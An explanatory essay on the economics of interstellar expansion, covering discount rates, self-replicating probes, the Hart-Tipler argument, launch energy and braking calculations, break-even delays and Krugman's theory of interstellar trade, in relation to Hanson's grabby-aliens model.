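# Does interstellar expansion pay? Economic incentives and Robin Hanson's grabby-aliens model

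## The question and the background it needs

Interstellar expansion is the spread of a civilisation, or of machines it has built, from its home star to other stars. Humans have not tried it. The few small craft they have sent out of the Solar System will not stop at another star.

The sponsors of a mission to another star must spend money, energy and materials now, and any return would come decades or millennia later. The question is whether any civilisation, ours or another, would have reason to send one. The answer bears on an old puzzle in astronomy. The Galaxy is old and has a great many stars, yet nobody has found evidence of another civilisation in it. If expansion never pays, the sky could look empty even in a Galaxy with many inhabitants. If it pays even occasionally, the emptiness is harder to explain unless civilisations are rare. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens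 Are Also Rare* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson with Martin and colleagues, presents a model of "grabby" aliens that assumes some civilisations do expand. How far to believe the model depends partly on whether they would have reason to.

### Distances, waits and discounting

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.24 light years away, or about 40 trillion kilometres, according to the IAU Office of Astronomy for Education's *Glossary term* on the star. (A light year is the distance light travels in a year.) According to NASA, Voyager 1 took 35 years to reach interstellar space and will need 40,000 years to come within 1.7 light years of another star. A craft moving at a tenth of lightspeed, far faster than anything people have launched, would reach Proxima in about 42 years, and its first signal from there would take about four more years to reach Earth.

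The Galaxy is some 13 billion years old. Its disc is about 100,000 light years across, and it holds a few hundred billion stars, according to the European Space Agency's *Anatomy of the Milky Way* (2018). So the same voyage can be far too long for an investor and very short compared with the Galaxy's age.

An investor values a later gain less than the same gain today, and the discount rate is the yearly rate at which its value is marked down. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a promise of $1,000 is worth $970 today if the money comes in one year and about $941 if it comes in two, because each further year takes 3 per cent off whatever remains. If the money comes in a hundred years, the promise is worth about $48, and if it comes in 230 years, less than a dollar. Carl Shulman published a table of these discount factors on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2018). By this measure, a project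 that costs $100 now and pays back $1,000 in a century is a bad investment, since that return is worth only about $48 today.

Investors discount future returns mainly because the money has other uses. In *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, the economist Paul Krugman considered a merchant who makes a round trip between stars. If the trip takes N years each way, the voyage makes sense only if it earns more than the same capital would earn in interest-bearing bonds over 2N years. Risk is another reason to discount. Shulman points out that an investor who faces a 2 per cent yearly wealth tax, however patient, has to discount at 2 per cent or more, and wars and revolutions have a similar effect.

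Plain impatience is another of these reasons, and the hardest to defend. Another post on Reflective Disequilibrium describes a spacecraft that carries away a sealed habitat of rabbits in suspended animation, never to interact with our world again. The rabbits will wake, live happily for a time and die. Anyone with a strong pure preference for the present must think the mission much more valuable if the rabbits wake after five years than if they wake after fifty, even if the missions are otherwise identical. Another species might lack this impatience, but the other two reasons would almost certainly still apply, since capital has competing uses and can be lost under any government.

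Hannah, interviewed for Scientific American's *Why Would Anyone Invest in Interstellar Travel?*, could think of no historical precedent for an investment that would take as long to pay back as interstellar travel. The nearest parallel was the Suez Canal, which private investors funded entirely, but its shareholders got their money back relatively fast.

### Self-replicating probes

The cost changes a good deal if the sponsors need to build only the first ship. A self-replicating probe is a machine that builds copies of itself from material at its destination and sends them on. People often call such craft von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory of self-reproducing machines. Robert Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980) examined whether they were feasible and argued that relatively few of them could search the whole Milky Way,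 given enough time.

In the same year, the physicist Frank Tipler (1980) built an argument about aliens around the probe in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*. His probe carries a machine of roughly human intelligence that can build any device, including itself, from a program and raw materials. It brakes at the target star and looks for those materials in asteroids, comets and other debris, which he expected to find around practically every star. It then copies itself and its rocket, and launches the copies towards the nearest stars. After that it can explore the system and report home, or do research. It can also build a space habitat, synthesise fertilised eggs of its makers' species from stored genetic information, and have robots raise the children.

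The sponsors pay for only the first few probes. Tipler wrote that the rest go out "with no further expense to the original species" (quoted in Centauri Dreams, *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell*, 2026). He estimated that the whole programme would cost about $3 billion with the rockets of his day, a tenth of the cost of Apollo.

Tipler recognized that the cheap first probe would travel at only about 0.0003 of lightspeed, so its sponsors would hear nothing from another star for some 10,000 years. The probe could then build and fuel much faster craft at its destination, where the fuel would cost the sponsors nothing, and they could expect news of several new systems a year. Tipler thought an intelligent species need only be patient, but an investor with a discount rate of 3 per cent would value returns that distant at almost nothing.

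No one has built such a machine. Tipler argued that the rockets already existed and only the computing was missing, and he relied on experts who expected a suitable machine within a century. The engineer Alex Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, thinks one will be built soon. The astronomer David Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, attributes the recent revival of interest to 3D printing, artificial intelligence and commercial space flight.

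### Fact A

The astrophysicist Michael Hart gave the puzzle about the empty sky its sharpest form in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). He started from the observation that "there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." He called this Fact A and insisted that it needs explaining like any other fact. He argued that if other civilisations existed in the Galaxy, they would in time have achieved space travel and settled it, much as humans settled the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. Tipler added self-replicating probes to the reasoning, and the combined version is now called the Hart-Tipler argument.

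The argument depends on there having been enough time for probes to cross the Galaxy. Tipler's slow probe travels at 90 kilometres a second, a speed he thought chemical rockets could reach by swinging past Jupiter and then firing close to the Sun. If it hops between stars five light years apart, each hop takes about 16,700 years, and we can add 1,000 years at each stop for building the next generation. Crossing 100,000 light years then takes 20,000 hops of about 17,700 years each, or roughly 350 million years, which is under 3 per cent of the age of the Galaxy.

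Faster probes greatly shorten this time. Tipler estimated 4 million years for craft that travel at a twentieth of lightspeed and stop for a century at each star. Hart estimated that ships at a tenth of lightspeed would take 650,000 years to cover most of the Galaxy, or about twice that if the pauses last as long as the voyages. Even at speeds like Voyager's, it would take about 2 billion years, according to a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright reported in Centauri Dreams. An estimate of the speed could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still leave more than enough time.

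Hart sorted the other explanations into four kinds. One is that interstellar travel is physically impracticable. He answered that a nuclear rocket could travel at a tenth of lightspeed with fuel of about nine times its own weight. Another is that nobody has had time to arrive yet, but then the first starfaring species must have set out within the last 2 million years of a history of some 10 billion, which would be a remarkable coincidence. A third is that visitors came once and left, but that doesn't explain why none of them, and nobody after them, stayed.

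The remaining kind of explanation concerns motive, and holds that the aliens could come but choose not to. Hart called such explanations sociological, and his reply to them has lasted best. If the inhabitants of a planet of Vega prefer spiritual contemplation to travel, that may explain why they did not visit in 600,000 BC. It does not explain why they stayed away in 599,000 BC, by which time their tastes may have changed, or why the inhabitants of Procyon, Sirius or Altair did not come. An explanation from motive has to hold for every civilisation at every stage of its history. Later writers call overlooking this the "monocultural fallacy".

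Kipping has recently made the demand much stricter by letting the probes leave the Galaxy. In his model, a wave that starts anywhere spreads at a constant speed and never stops. At a tenth of lightspeed, with the earliest waves starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now even if only about one galaxy in a million had ever launched one. Whatever holds civilisations back would have to work almost without exception. The figure depends on the strong assumption that waves never stop, which Tipler also made in a later restatement, *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007).

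The argument has always had critics, of whom Carl Sagan and William Newman are the best known. Freitas, who had helped to develop the idea of the probe, called the reasoning a sophism in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985). One weak point is that Tipler's argument requires the Solar System to contain no alien probes at all, and most of it remains unsearched. Hart's requires only that nobody from elsewhere has settled on Earth, which few astronomers dispute. Tipler conceded that a sufficiently advanced machine could stay hidden, but he thought early arrivals would more likely have left the asteroid belt full of debris.

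A subtler difficulty is an observer selection effect. Observers like us can exist only where no expanding civilisation has already arrived, so we would find Fact A to be true whether such civilisations were very rare or had settled nearly everywhere else. Fact A is still evidence that no wave of settlement has reached Earth. It is much weaker evidence about how common such waves are across the universe, and Kipping himself reaches different answers to that question depending on how he reasons about observers.

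### Who has to gain

One of the more mundane explanations of Fact A is that nobody would pay for interstellar expansion. Centauri Dreams' *An Economic Answer to the Fermi Paradox?* (2006) discusses a version by a writer called Myrhaf, who assumed that the only realistic starship is a slow one on which generations live and die. Myrhaf argued that governments are too inefficient to build such a ship, companies would not wait for the return, and charity is unlikely to cover the cost.

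This is a sociological explanation in Hart's classification, but it has an advantage over the contemplative Vegans, because every civilisation faces a long wait for any return, whatever its tastes. The distances between stars and the speed of light are the same for everybody. Civilisations differ in how much the wait matters to them. Centauri Dreams replied to Myrhaf that a people whose star was dying would pay for survival, and that a philanthropist who thinks in centuries can raise the money through compound interest. Shulman doubts that poor returns can be a major part of the answer, because that would require an extreme convergence among civilisations.

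The dispute is hard to settle partly because "pay" can mean three things, and people often mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

In the narrowest sense, expansion pays if it brings a return to its sponsors, the people who stay at home and bear the cost. They gain only if the colony sends something back, most plausibly information such as designs, research results or entertainment, which can travel by signal. They also need the colony to honour the arrangement. Reflective Disequilibrium notes that if the colonists become a new trading partner for everyone at home, the colony is a public good. The sponsors bear the cost but share the benefit with all their neighbours, so everyone has a reason to let somebody else go first.

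Settlers gain a star's worth of energy and material on arrival, without waiting for a signal to cross back or relying on anyone to keep a promise. A mission could therefore be good for its passengers even if it ruined its shareholders. Shulman suggests that the wealthy might fund a voyage in order to be on it.

Expansion can also result from the survival of lineages, which does not require anyone to gain. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) considers a wave of colonies that differ in their values, act independently and have spread for a long time. The colonies at its edge are those that move on fastest, because the others have fallen behind. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) describes how the inhabitants of that edge might live. Their lives would be about as hard as those of most wild animals, with few luxuries, and on average only one of the "seeds" a colony launches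 would survive to found another. Few people would choose to go on those terms, but the lineage would continue anyway. Tipler's probes are an even clearer case, since they would go on copying themselves after the civilisation that launched them had died and nobody was left to benefit.

So a starship might still leave even if no investor would ever finance one. Fast-spreading lineages would come to hold most of the Galaxy, but that gives nobody a reason to start expanding, because selection among settlers can begin only once there are settlers.

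Hanson and colleagues call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands fast, lasts, visibly changes the volume it holds and keeps others from arising there. They argue that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, and that this sets a deadline for others to appear, which explains why humans have appeared so early in its history. They regard individual motives as "mostly irrelevant" once settlers compete, since behaviour that helps a group spread becomes more common whatever its members want. But somebody has to send the first ships, and if almost no civilisation ever has reason to, there may be too few grabby ones to set a deadline.

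## What a probe costs and what a star yields

Whoever sends the first ship must supply the energy to bring it up to speed. That energy depends only on the ship's mass and speed, so it is the same for every species and is the minimum that expansion requires. A star's output, which can also be stated in joules, is vastly larger. Much of the case that expansion is worthwhile rests on that difference.

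### Launching and stopping

A ship of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of

E = (γ − 1)mc², with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. The factor γ is almost exactly 1 at everyday speeds and grows without limit as v approaches c. At a tenth of lightspeed it is 1.005, and each kilogram of ship carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules. At the 90 kilometres a second of Tipler's slow probe a kilogram carries about 110,000 times less, which helps to explain his low price. Close to lightspeed, extra energy achieves very little. A reader of *Relativistic Colonization*, an essay on very fast settlement, objected that going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes a great deal of energy for hardly any gain. By the formula, the last one per cent of speed multiplies the energy by three and a half.

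The ship also has to stop, because a probe that flies past a star at a tenth of lightspeed cannot mine its asteroids. The launching machinery can stay at home, perhaps as a laser or a long electromagnetic gun. The brakes have to travel, and the launcher must accelerate them along with everything else. If the brake is a rocket, the relativistic rocket equation gives the mass the ship needs at launch:

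launch mass = payload × exp[(c/u) × artanh(v/c)]

Here u is the speed of the rocket's exhaust. At low speeds artanh(v/c), the inverse hyperbolic tangent, is almost equal to v/c, so the exponent is roughly v/u, the ship's speed divided by its exhaust speed. A ship that flies many times faster than its exhaust needs an enormous amount of fuel.

In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) assumes exhaust speeds of 0.04c for a fission rocket, 0.119c for a fusion rocket and c for a photon rocket, an ideal engine that turns all its fuel into light. The equation then gives the following launch masses per unit of payload. The last column shows the launch energy for a 500-tonne payload with a fusion brake.

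| Cruising speed | Fission brake | Fusion brake | Photon brake | Launch energy, 500 tonnes, fusion brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 12 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 5.3 × 10²⁰ J |
| 0.2c | 159 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 5.1 × 10²¹ J |
| 0.5c | 920,000 | 101 | 1.7 | 7.0 × 10²³ J |
| 0.8c | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 10,200 | 3.0 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ J |

Doubling the speed of the fusion-braked ship from 0.1c to 0.2c takes almost ten times as much launch energy. Each kilogram needs about four times the kinetic energy, and the rest of the increase comes from accelerating the extra fuel the ship needs for braking.

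The fusion figures are somewhat generous. An exhaust speed of 0.119c corresponds to fusing ordinary hydrogen all the way to helium, as the Sun does. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) assumed deuterium and tritium, the easiest fuels to fuse, and counted 5 per cent of the rocket as structure. Their exhaust speed was 0.0843c, which would raise the launch mass at 0.1c from 2.3 to 3.3 times the payload.

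A ship might also brake without fuel by dragging a magnetic field through the charged particles of interstellar space. According to *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026), the necessary structures would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and would weigh tonnes even if made of materials that do not yet exist, so only heavy craft could carry them. A 500-tonne payload might well be heavy enough to carry one, and a working brake would cut the launch mass to little more than the payload.

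### Speed against numbers

A civilisation with a fixed stock of resources can send many slow probes or fewer fast ones. Sandberg derives the exchange rate. Suppose the stock has mass R, a fraction f of it becomes probes of mass m each, and the civilisation converts the rest entirely into energy. There are then fR/m probes, and the energy available to launch them is (1 − f)Rc². Accelerating them all takes (γ − 1)fRc². If the two energies are equal, R and c² cancel and γ = 1/f. Putting that into the definition of γ gives

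v = c√(1 − f²)

A graph of speed against f, the fraction of its stock that a civilisation burns, is a quarter circle, so speed rises steeply at first. A civilisation that burns half a per cent of its stock and builds probes from the rest can send them all at 0.1c. If it burns half, it gets about half as many probes, travelling at 0.87c. To reach 0.995c, it has to burn nine tenths.

Complete conversion of matter into energy is a strong assumption. Fusing hydrogen releases only about 0.7 per cent of its mass, so a civilisation that powered its launches with fusion would have to burn about 42 per cent of the stock to reach 0.1c. The formula also treats the mass of a probe as fixed, although a faster probe needs more braking fuel. At 0.87c a fusion-braked probe weighs about 64,000 times its payload, so the number of payloads that arrive falls much faster with speed than the quarter circle shows.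 Unless engines come close to the photon rocket, braking limits speed long before the energy available for launch does. A civilisation would mainly want such high speeds if it expected rivals.

### Dust and radiation

Interstellar space contains a little gas and even less dust. A typical dust grain weighs around 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms and hits a ship travelling at 0.1c with about half a joule. Repeated hits erode the ship. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) estimates about half a millimetre of erosion on a trip to Proxima at near-relativistic speed. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* reports that about a centimetre of graphite or quartz should stop all but the largest grains.

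Those largest grains are rare, but *Beyond Beryllium* (2026), a search for better shield materials, reports that they can strike with megajoules of energy. Sandberg sets an upper limit on speed where the energy of one impact equals the energy of all the chemical bonds in the craft, which for diamond is about 66 megajoules per kilogram. If the grain weighs 2.5 micrograms, which he treats as a plausible hazard, a 30-gram craft, though cheap to launch, reaches its limit at about 0.13c, while a 500-tonne craft has no practical limit. The true limit for the small craft is lower, since an impact can wreck a machine without breaking every bond in it.

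Sponsors can launch spare probes to make up for those destroyed by dust. If a craft with cross-section σ travels a distance L through dangerous grains of density ρ, its chance of meeting none is e^(−σLρ), so on average it takes e^(σLρ) launches for one to arrive. Because this number grows exponentially with distance, a spare or two is enough up to a certain distance, and well beyond it no realistic fleet is large enough. Armstrong and Sandberg considered voyages between galaxies at 0.99c, with craft that fold down to a cross-section of one square centimetre. They needed about 31 launches per arrival and rounded up to 40. If large grains were ten times as common, they would need about 7 × 10¹⁴. They named dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points of their design. A trip to a neighbouring star is far shorter, though the dust inside a galaxy is denser.

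Interstellar gas hits a fast ship as a beam of protons. At 0.87c, the beam delivers 46 kilowatts to each square metre of the bow, by Sandberg's formula. At 0.1c it delivers about 14 watts, roughly a hundredth of the intensity of sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun. *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026) finds that the gas would barely slow a large relativistic probe, but the hull would absorb tens of megawatts. Gas and dust therefore make travel near lightspeed difficult, but they do not rule out travel at a tenth of lightspeed for a craft with a decent shield.

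### How heavy a payload

The least certain number in the calculation is the mass of the machine that must reach the star. Freitas's 1980 design for a self-reproducing probe had a 500-tonne replicator that would take 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathered fuel slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg treat this mass as an upper bound, since Freitas assumed very little beyond the technology of his day.

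Armstrong and Sandberg's main case assumes a 30-gram probe, a figure they support by analogy with living things. The smallest acorn weighs about a gram and grows into an oak, which is in effect a solar-powered factory for more acorns. The smallest seed weighs a millionth of a gram. At the storage density of DNA, a few grams would hold the probe's blueprints and the artificial intelligence to run it. They also cite a design for a molecular assembler of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, but treat it only as a lower bound because there is no known way to build it.

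The acorn analogy is imperfect because an acorn grows in soil, water and air that earlier life has prepared, and an asteroid offers no such environment. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that growing on an asteroid would be harder for a replicator than growing on Earth is for an acorn. They allow for this by giving the replicator 29 grams more mass than an acorn and tools no plant has, such as lasers and mass spectrometers, but nobody knows whether the extra mass is enough.

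"Eternity in Six Hours" calculates the energy needed to send 30-gram replicators to every galaxy within reach. It assumes collectors around the Sun that capture a third of its output and a launcher that wastes half of the energy it receives. The most energy-intensive version, in which the replicators travel at 0.8c and brake by fusion, would take six hours of the collectors' output. With 500-tonne replicators, it would take 11,400 years of output.

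### A worked example: 500 tonnes at a tenth of lightspeed

On a short trip at 0.1c, a ship carrying the heavy payload and a fusion brake with an exhaust speed of 0.119c has a launch-to-payload mass ratio of e^(artanh(0.1)/0.119), or about 2.32. It therefore weighs about 1,160 tonnes at launch, including 660 tonnes of brake. At 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram, it needs about 5.3 × 10²⁰ joules.

The world's total energy supply passed 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules, in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. One launch would take nearly 90 per cent of that, or 80 per cent of the International Energy Agency's higher count of 655 exajoules, reported in Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). A launcher that wasted half its energy would need about 21 months of the world's supply. At five cents a kilowatt-hour,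 the energy alone would cost about $7 trillion with a perfectly efficient launcher and $15 trillion with the wasteful one.

A Sun-like star emits about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, enough to launch the ship every 1.4 microseconds. A civilisation that captured a billionth of its own star's light would have about 20,000 times as much energy as humanity uses now, and could collect enough for a perfectly efficient launch in 23 minutes. The mission is therefore close to out of reach for us, but would take only a small share of the energy available to a civilisation only modestly established in its own planetary system.

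A 30-gram payload at the same speed needs about 9 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $440,000 at the same price. Higher speed can cancel the saving. In Armstrong and Sandberg's case of 30 grams sent at half lightspeed with a fission brake, the craft weighs 35 tonnes at launch and needs 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules, almost as much as the 500-tonne payload needs at a tenth of lightspeed.

### What the sum leaves out

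Those figures cover only the energy, and a launch also needs a machine to deliver it. Spread over a year, the 500-tonne launch would draw 17 terawatts, not far below the whole world's rate of energy use. The acceleration would be only about a tenth of Earth's gravity, but a laser would have to stay on target out to a twentieth of a light year. A gun that accelerated its load at a thousand times Earth's gravity would finish in under an hour, but its barrel would be 46 million kilometres long. Only a civilisation with a large industry in space could build either machine, and the cost of that industry should be counted unless it already exists for other reasons.

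The cost of development is also missing, and nobody can price a machine that hasn't been fully designed. If one ship in ten arrives in working order, the sponsors should expect to pay for ten ships for each one that works.

In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025), like Tipler, counts later generations of probes as free and so spreads the first probe's cost over all of them. But the sponsors have to pay that cost in full before any later generation exists.

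The yield also needs a correction, because a newly arrived probe collects almost none of the star's light. Suppose it starts with one square kilometre of solar panels that are one-third efficient, at Earth's distance from a Sun-like star. Without adding more panels, it would need about 37,000 years to gather the energy that launched the ship. If the machines double the area every five years, they gather that much in about 62 years. If each doubling takes 500 years, the time Freitas allowed for one copy, they need about 2,850. Only machines that can multiply can therefore collect much of a star's output, and for anyone who discounts the future, how fast they multiply matters as much as how long the voyage takes.

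Armstrong and Sandberg illustrate fast multiplication with a plan to dismantle Mercury and turn it into collectors around the Sun. The work starts with a square kilometre of panels, uses a tenth of the energy to lift rock off the planet, and allows five years to turn each batch of rock into new collectors. Assuming full automation from the first day, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

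### How near the machines are

Ellery expects self-replicating machines soon and thinks they may arrive before interstellar propulsion. The laboratory evidence is modest so far. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025) reports a direct-current motor made entirely of 3D-printed parts. Nearly every machine in a self-copying factory would need motors, including the excavator, the pumps and the printer itself. The experimenters had to assemble the motor by hand, and it performed poorly because they could not pack the copper coils tightly enough. They consider it a significant step towards a self-replicating machine, which would also have to print its sensors and electronics and make its own feedstock from rock.

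*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that assemble copies of themselves from identical modules that snap together with magnets. A five-module robot collected five loose modules, which folded into a second robot of the same shape and broke away. A three-module robot also copied itself. Each version succeeded once, with a person steering the parent throughout, and nobody has yet tested whether the offspring can make another. The modules were supplied complete, with battery, motors and microcontroller inside, so the robot copied only the arrangement of its parts. A probe on an asteroid would also have to make the parts.

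Industry has made more progress on production volume. TechRadar's *UBTech reveals world-first robot factory* describes a Chinese plant that builds a humanoid robot every ten minutes, about 10,000 a year. If such robots could staff the mines, smelters and chip plants that supply their own factory, the system could replicate itself, but it would weigh far more than 500 tonnes. A probe also needs to make all its own parts, but it has to be small enough to launch.

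Self-replicating systems can be small and quick to reproduce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers how fast an automated economy might grow, points out that fruit flies have brains, digestion and limbs, and can still double their biomass in less than a week in ideal conditions, where their food is supplied. This shows that physics allows such machines, but it is weaker evidence about when anyone will build one.

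## Whether the return survives the wait

A self-replicating probe could give its sponsors the use of a whole star, but only decades or centuries after they paid for the launch. Carl Shulman argued in a 2018 post on Reflective Disequilibrium that the return could be large enough to justify that wait, at the interest rates investors can earn today and for people who never leave home. He assumed a civilisation with advanced robots and space industry that sends out one or a handful of probes.

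### What a colony could send home

People at home can't directly use sunlight at another star, so the machines there have to turn it into something that can travel. Shulman's main candidate is information. The colony could do research and send back results and blueprints, or search the vast number of possible stories and films for good ones, a business he calls "Extrasolar Hollywood". The work has to be able to go on in parallel, because a question to even the nearest colony takes more than eight years to answer. If people at home would have spent even a tiny share of their resources on such work, the colony saves them that effort.

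Physical cargo is harder to justify. Shulman guesses that a fast freighter might deliver goods whose usable energy is half, a thousandth or even less of the energy spent sending them. That could still suit goods that are very valuable for their weight, such as antimatter, elements that are costly to make, or data storage if shipping it ever becomes cheaper than sending signals. Slow freight wastes far less energy. At 0.001c, a kilogram of hydrogen carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁰ joules of kinetic energy, and fusing it would yield about 14,000 times as much. Shulman suggests speeds like this, or lower, for patient people who want to bring harvested resources home. At 0.001c, cargo from Alpha Centauri A, the nearest Sun-like star, would take 4,400 years to arrive.

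Others doubt that freight would ever pay. Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, considers profitable freight highly improbable because transport costs so much. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, concludes that the benefit would have to be scientific knowledge.

Sponsors could also sell passage. Shulman expects that if wealth stays very unequal, some people will be able to pay to move to an emptier system with plenty of everything. Passengers would pay before departure, so the sponsor would not have to wait for its money. Over billions of years, as the Sun brightens and then fades, moving minds to other stars might also make more sense than hauling resources back.

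### The break-even delay

Suppose a mission costs C and brings back M times as much after T years. At a yearly discount rate r, that return is worth MCe^(−rT) today. It covers the cost as long as Me^(−rT) is at least 1, which means

T ≤ ln(M)/r

The right-hand side is the break-even delay, the longest wait at which the mission is still worth its cost. For the 500-tonne payload sent at a tenth of lightspeed, the launch needs about 5.3 × 10²⁰ joules. A Sun-like star emits about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. If one year of that output counts as the whole return, M is about 2 × 10¹³ and its natural logarithm is 30.6. The break-even delay is then roughly 1,000 years at 3 per cent and 440 years at 7 per cent.

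The table sets these delays beside Shulman's discount factors, which give the value today of a dollar due later.

| Discount rate | $1 due in 100 years | $1 due in 1,000 years | $1 due in 5,000 years | Break-even delay, M = 2 × 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.905 | $0.368 | $0.0067 | 30,600 years |
| 3% | $0.048 | $5.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | $7.2 × 10⁻⁶⁷ | 1,020 years |
| 7% | $0.0007 | $3.0 × 10⁻³² | $2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ | 440 years |
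| 10% | $0.00003 | $1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | $1.6 × 10⁻²²⁹ | 310 years |

The delay depends on the logarithm of M, so even large errors in the estimate change it little. At 3 per cent, the delay is 230 years shorter if the true return is a thousand times smaller than estimated, and 230 years longer if it is a thousand times larger.

Shulman points out that a star shines for billions of years, so the total harvest is at least 10²⁵ times the energy of the trip. But an investor who discounts future returns gains little from the later years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, an endless stream of equal yearly payments is worth only about 33 of them, so counting the star's whole future instead of a single year's output lengthens the break-even delay by less than 120 years.

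### Fast and slow ships

The wait consists of the flight, the building time, and the few years a signal takes to return. The building time is the hardest to guess. Starting from one square kilometre of panels, the machines must double their area 58 times to surround the star at Earth's distance from the Sun. At five years per doubling, this takes 290 years. The next table applies this figure to a trip to Alpha Centauri A. Slower ships need less energy, so each speed has its own M and its own break-even delay.

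| Cruising speed | Flight | Total wait | Break-even delay at 3% | Break-even delay at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 44 years | about 340 years | 1,020 years | 440 years |
| 0.01c | 440 years | about 730 years | 1,200 years | 520 years |
| 0.001c | 4,400 years | about 4,700 years | 1,360 years | 580 years |

At a tenth of lightspeed, the mission pays at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. At a hundredth, it pays at 3 per cent, but it pays at 7 per cent only if the machines finish within about 70 years. Shulman likewise concludes that at 1 per cent of lightspeed or less, investors would need low discount rates or fast construction. At a thousandth, the mission pays only at rates below about 0.9 per cent.

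A slower ship takes much less energy to launch, but the saving usually doesn't make up for the longer flight. Cutting the speed from 0.1c to 0.01c reduces the launch energy about 215-fold. At a 3 per cent discount rate, that makes up for 180 more years of waiting, but the flight takes almost 400 years longer. Only an investor with a discount rate below about 1.4 per cent would get a better return per joule from the slower ship.

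Shulman expects probes travelling at a high fraction of lightspeed to pay off easily. A mission at 0.5c with a fusion brake does pay, but at a rate of 7 per cent its margin is thinner than at 0.1c, because the braking fuel costs more than the saved years are worth.

If a colony's machines copy themselves too slowly, the investment can fail however fast the ship travels. A colony that doubles every five years grows at about 14 per cent a year, faster than money invested at 3 or 7 per cent, so it is worth letting it build until there is no room left around the star. A colony that doubles every 500 years, the copying time in Freitas's 1980 design, grows at 0.14 per cent a year. If it started with one square kilometre of panels, its output would never repay the launch energy at 3 per cent interest, even if the flight took no time.

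### Ships' clocks and planets' clocks

Time passes more slowly on a ship near lightspeed than on the planets. A crew that travels 100 light years and back at 0.99c ages about 28 years while 202 years pass at home. Krugman showed that investors must discount over the 202 years, which makes fast voyages look far less profitable than discounting over the ship's 28 years would.

The voyage has to earn more than a bond left at home, and the bond's value when the ship returns depends on how much time has passed on the planet. In this example, at 3 per cent, the bond would have grown 392-fold. A merchant who calculated interest by the ship's clock would accept a voyage that multiplied the money by 2.3, and would end up far poorer than a neighbour who had stayed at home with the bond. Krugman's First Fundamental Theorem of Interstellar Trade is that interest on goods in transit should be calculated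 by clocks in the planets' common frame of reference, assuming the two planets are roughly at rest relative to each other.

The theorem also covers a merchant who emigrates with the cargo and never returns. The merchant could instead buy a bond before leaving and, on arrival, sell it to someone about to travel the other way. The buyer would pay for the interest the bond will have earned by the end of their own voyage, so the cargo is only worth taking if it earns at least as much as the bond. The argument requires only that some people travel in each direction.

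Even if transport is free, trade between planets has to earn enough to cover interest. A round trip to Alpha Centauri at 0.1c takes 88 years, and at 3 per cent the money has to grow about 13-fold in that time. Trade in goods is therefore profitable only if relative prices on the two planets differ by about that factor.

Krugman's second theorem is that if investors can hold assets on both planets, competition will make the interest rates equal. An investor could ship goods out, put the proceeds into the other planet's bonds for some years, and ship goods back. The whole sequence must earn what a home bond would earn over the same period. The voyages earn the home rate, so the foreign bonds must earn it too. So investors could not escape a high rate at home by lending to a colony, and a settled colony would not offer them a better rate for long. But the proof assumes constant prices and perfect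 forecasts, and a colony that doubles every five years would hardly have constant prices.

High speed shortens the wait for the passenger. The economist Tyler Cowen, commenting on Krugman's paper in 2008, imagined someone who leaves a penny in a savings account, takes a very fast flight and comes back many years later as a billionaire, having hardly aged. Cowen described this as buying a lower time preference with fuel. The prospect might tempt a migrant, but shareholders at home would still wait the full time. At a tenth of lightspeed, the crew would save about 80 days on a 44-year flight.

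### What the energy is worth

M has so far been a ratio of energies, but the sponsors care about value, and a joule at Alpha Centauri is worth less to them than a joule at home, perhaps far less. If it is worth a millionth as much, M falls to 2 × 10⁷ and the break-even delay falls to 560 years at 3 per cent or 240 years at 7 per cent. The ship at 0.1c, which has a 340-year wait, would still pay at 3 per cent but not at 7.

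A fixed markdown of this kind may make Shulman's case look stronger than it is, because each extra unit of information is probably worth less than the one before. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that material resources in general bring diminishing benefits, so old societies would have little reason to settle everything they could reach. Diminishing returns reduce the value of later stars much more than that of the first. If value grows with the logarithm of the energy available, and the home civilisation already uses all the energy of its own star, the first new star doubles its supply, and the next hundred together add less than six times as much value as that first one.

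Corbet makes the related argument that after probes had visited thousands of small red stars, a visit to one more would probably teach their makers very little, and they would eventually lose interest in exploring. This argument is weaker against Shulman's investors, because the films and designs Shulman has in mind are made using a star's energy, which a dull system can supply as well as an interesting one. The returns on those goods diminish too, but nobody knows how quickly.

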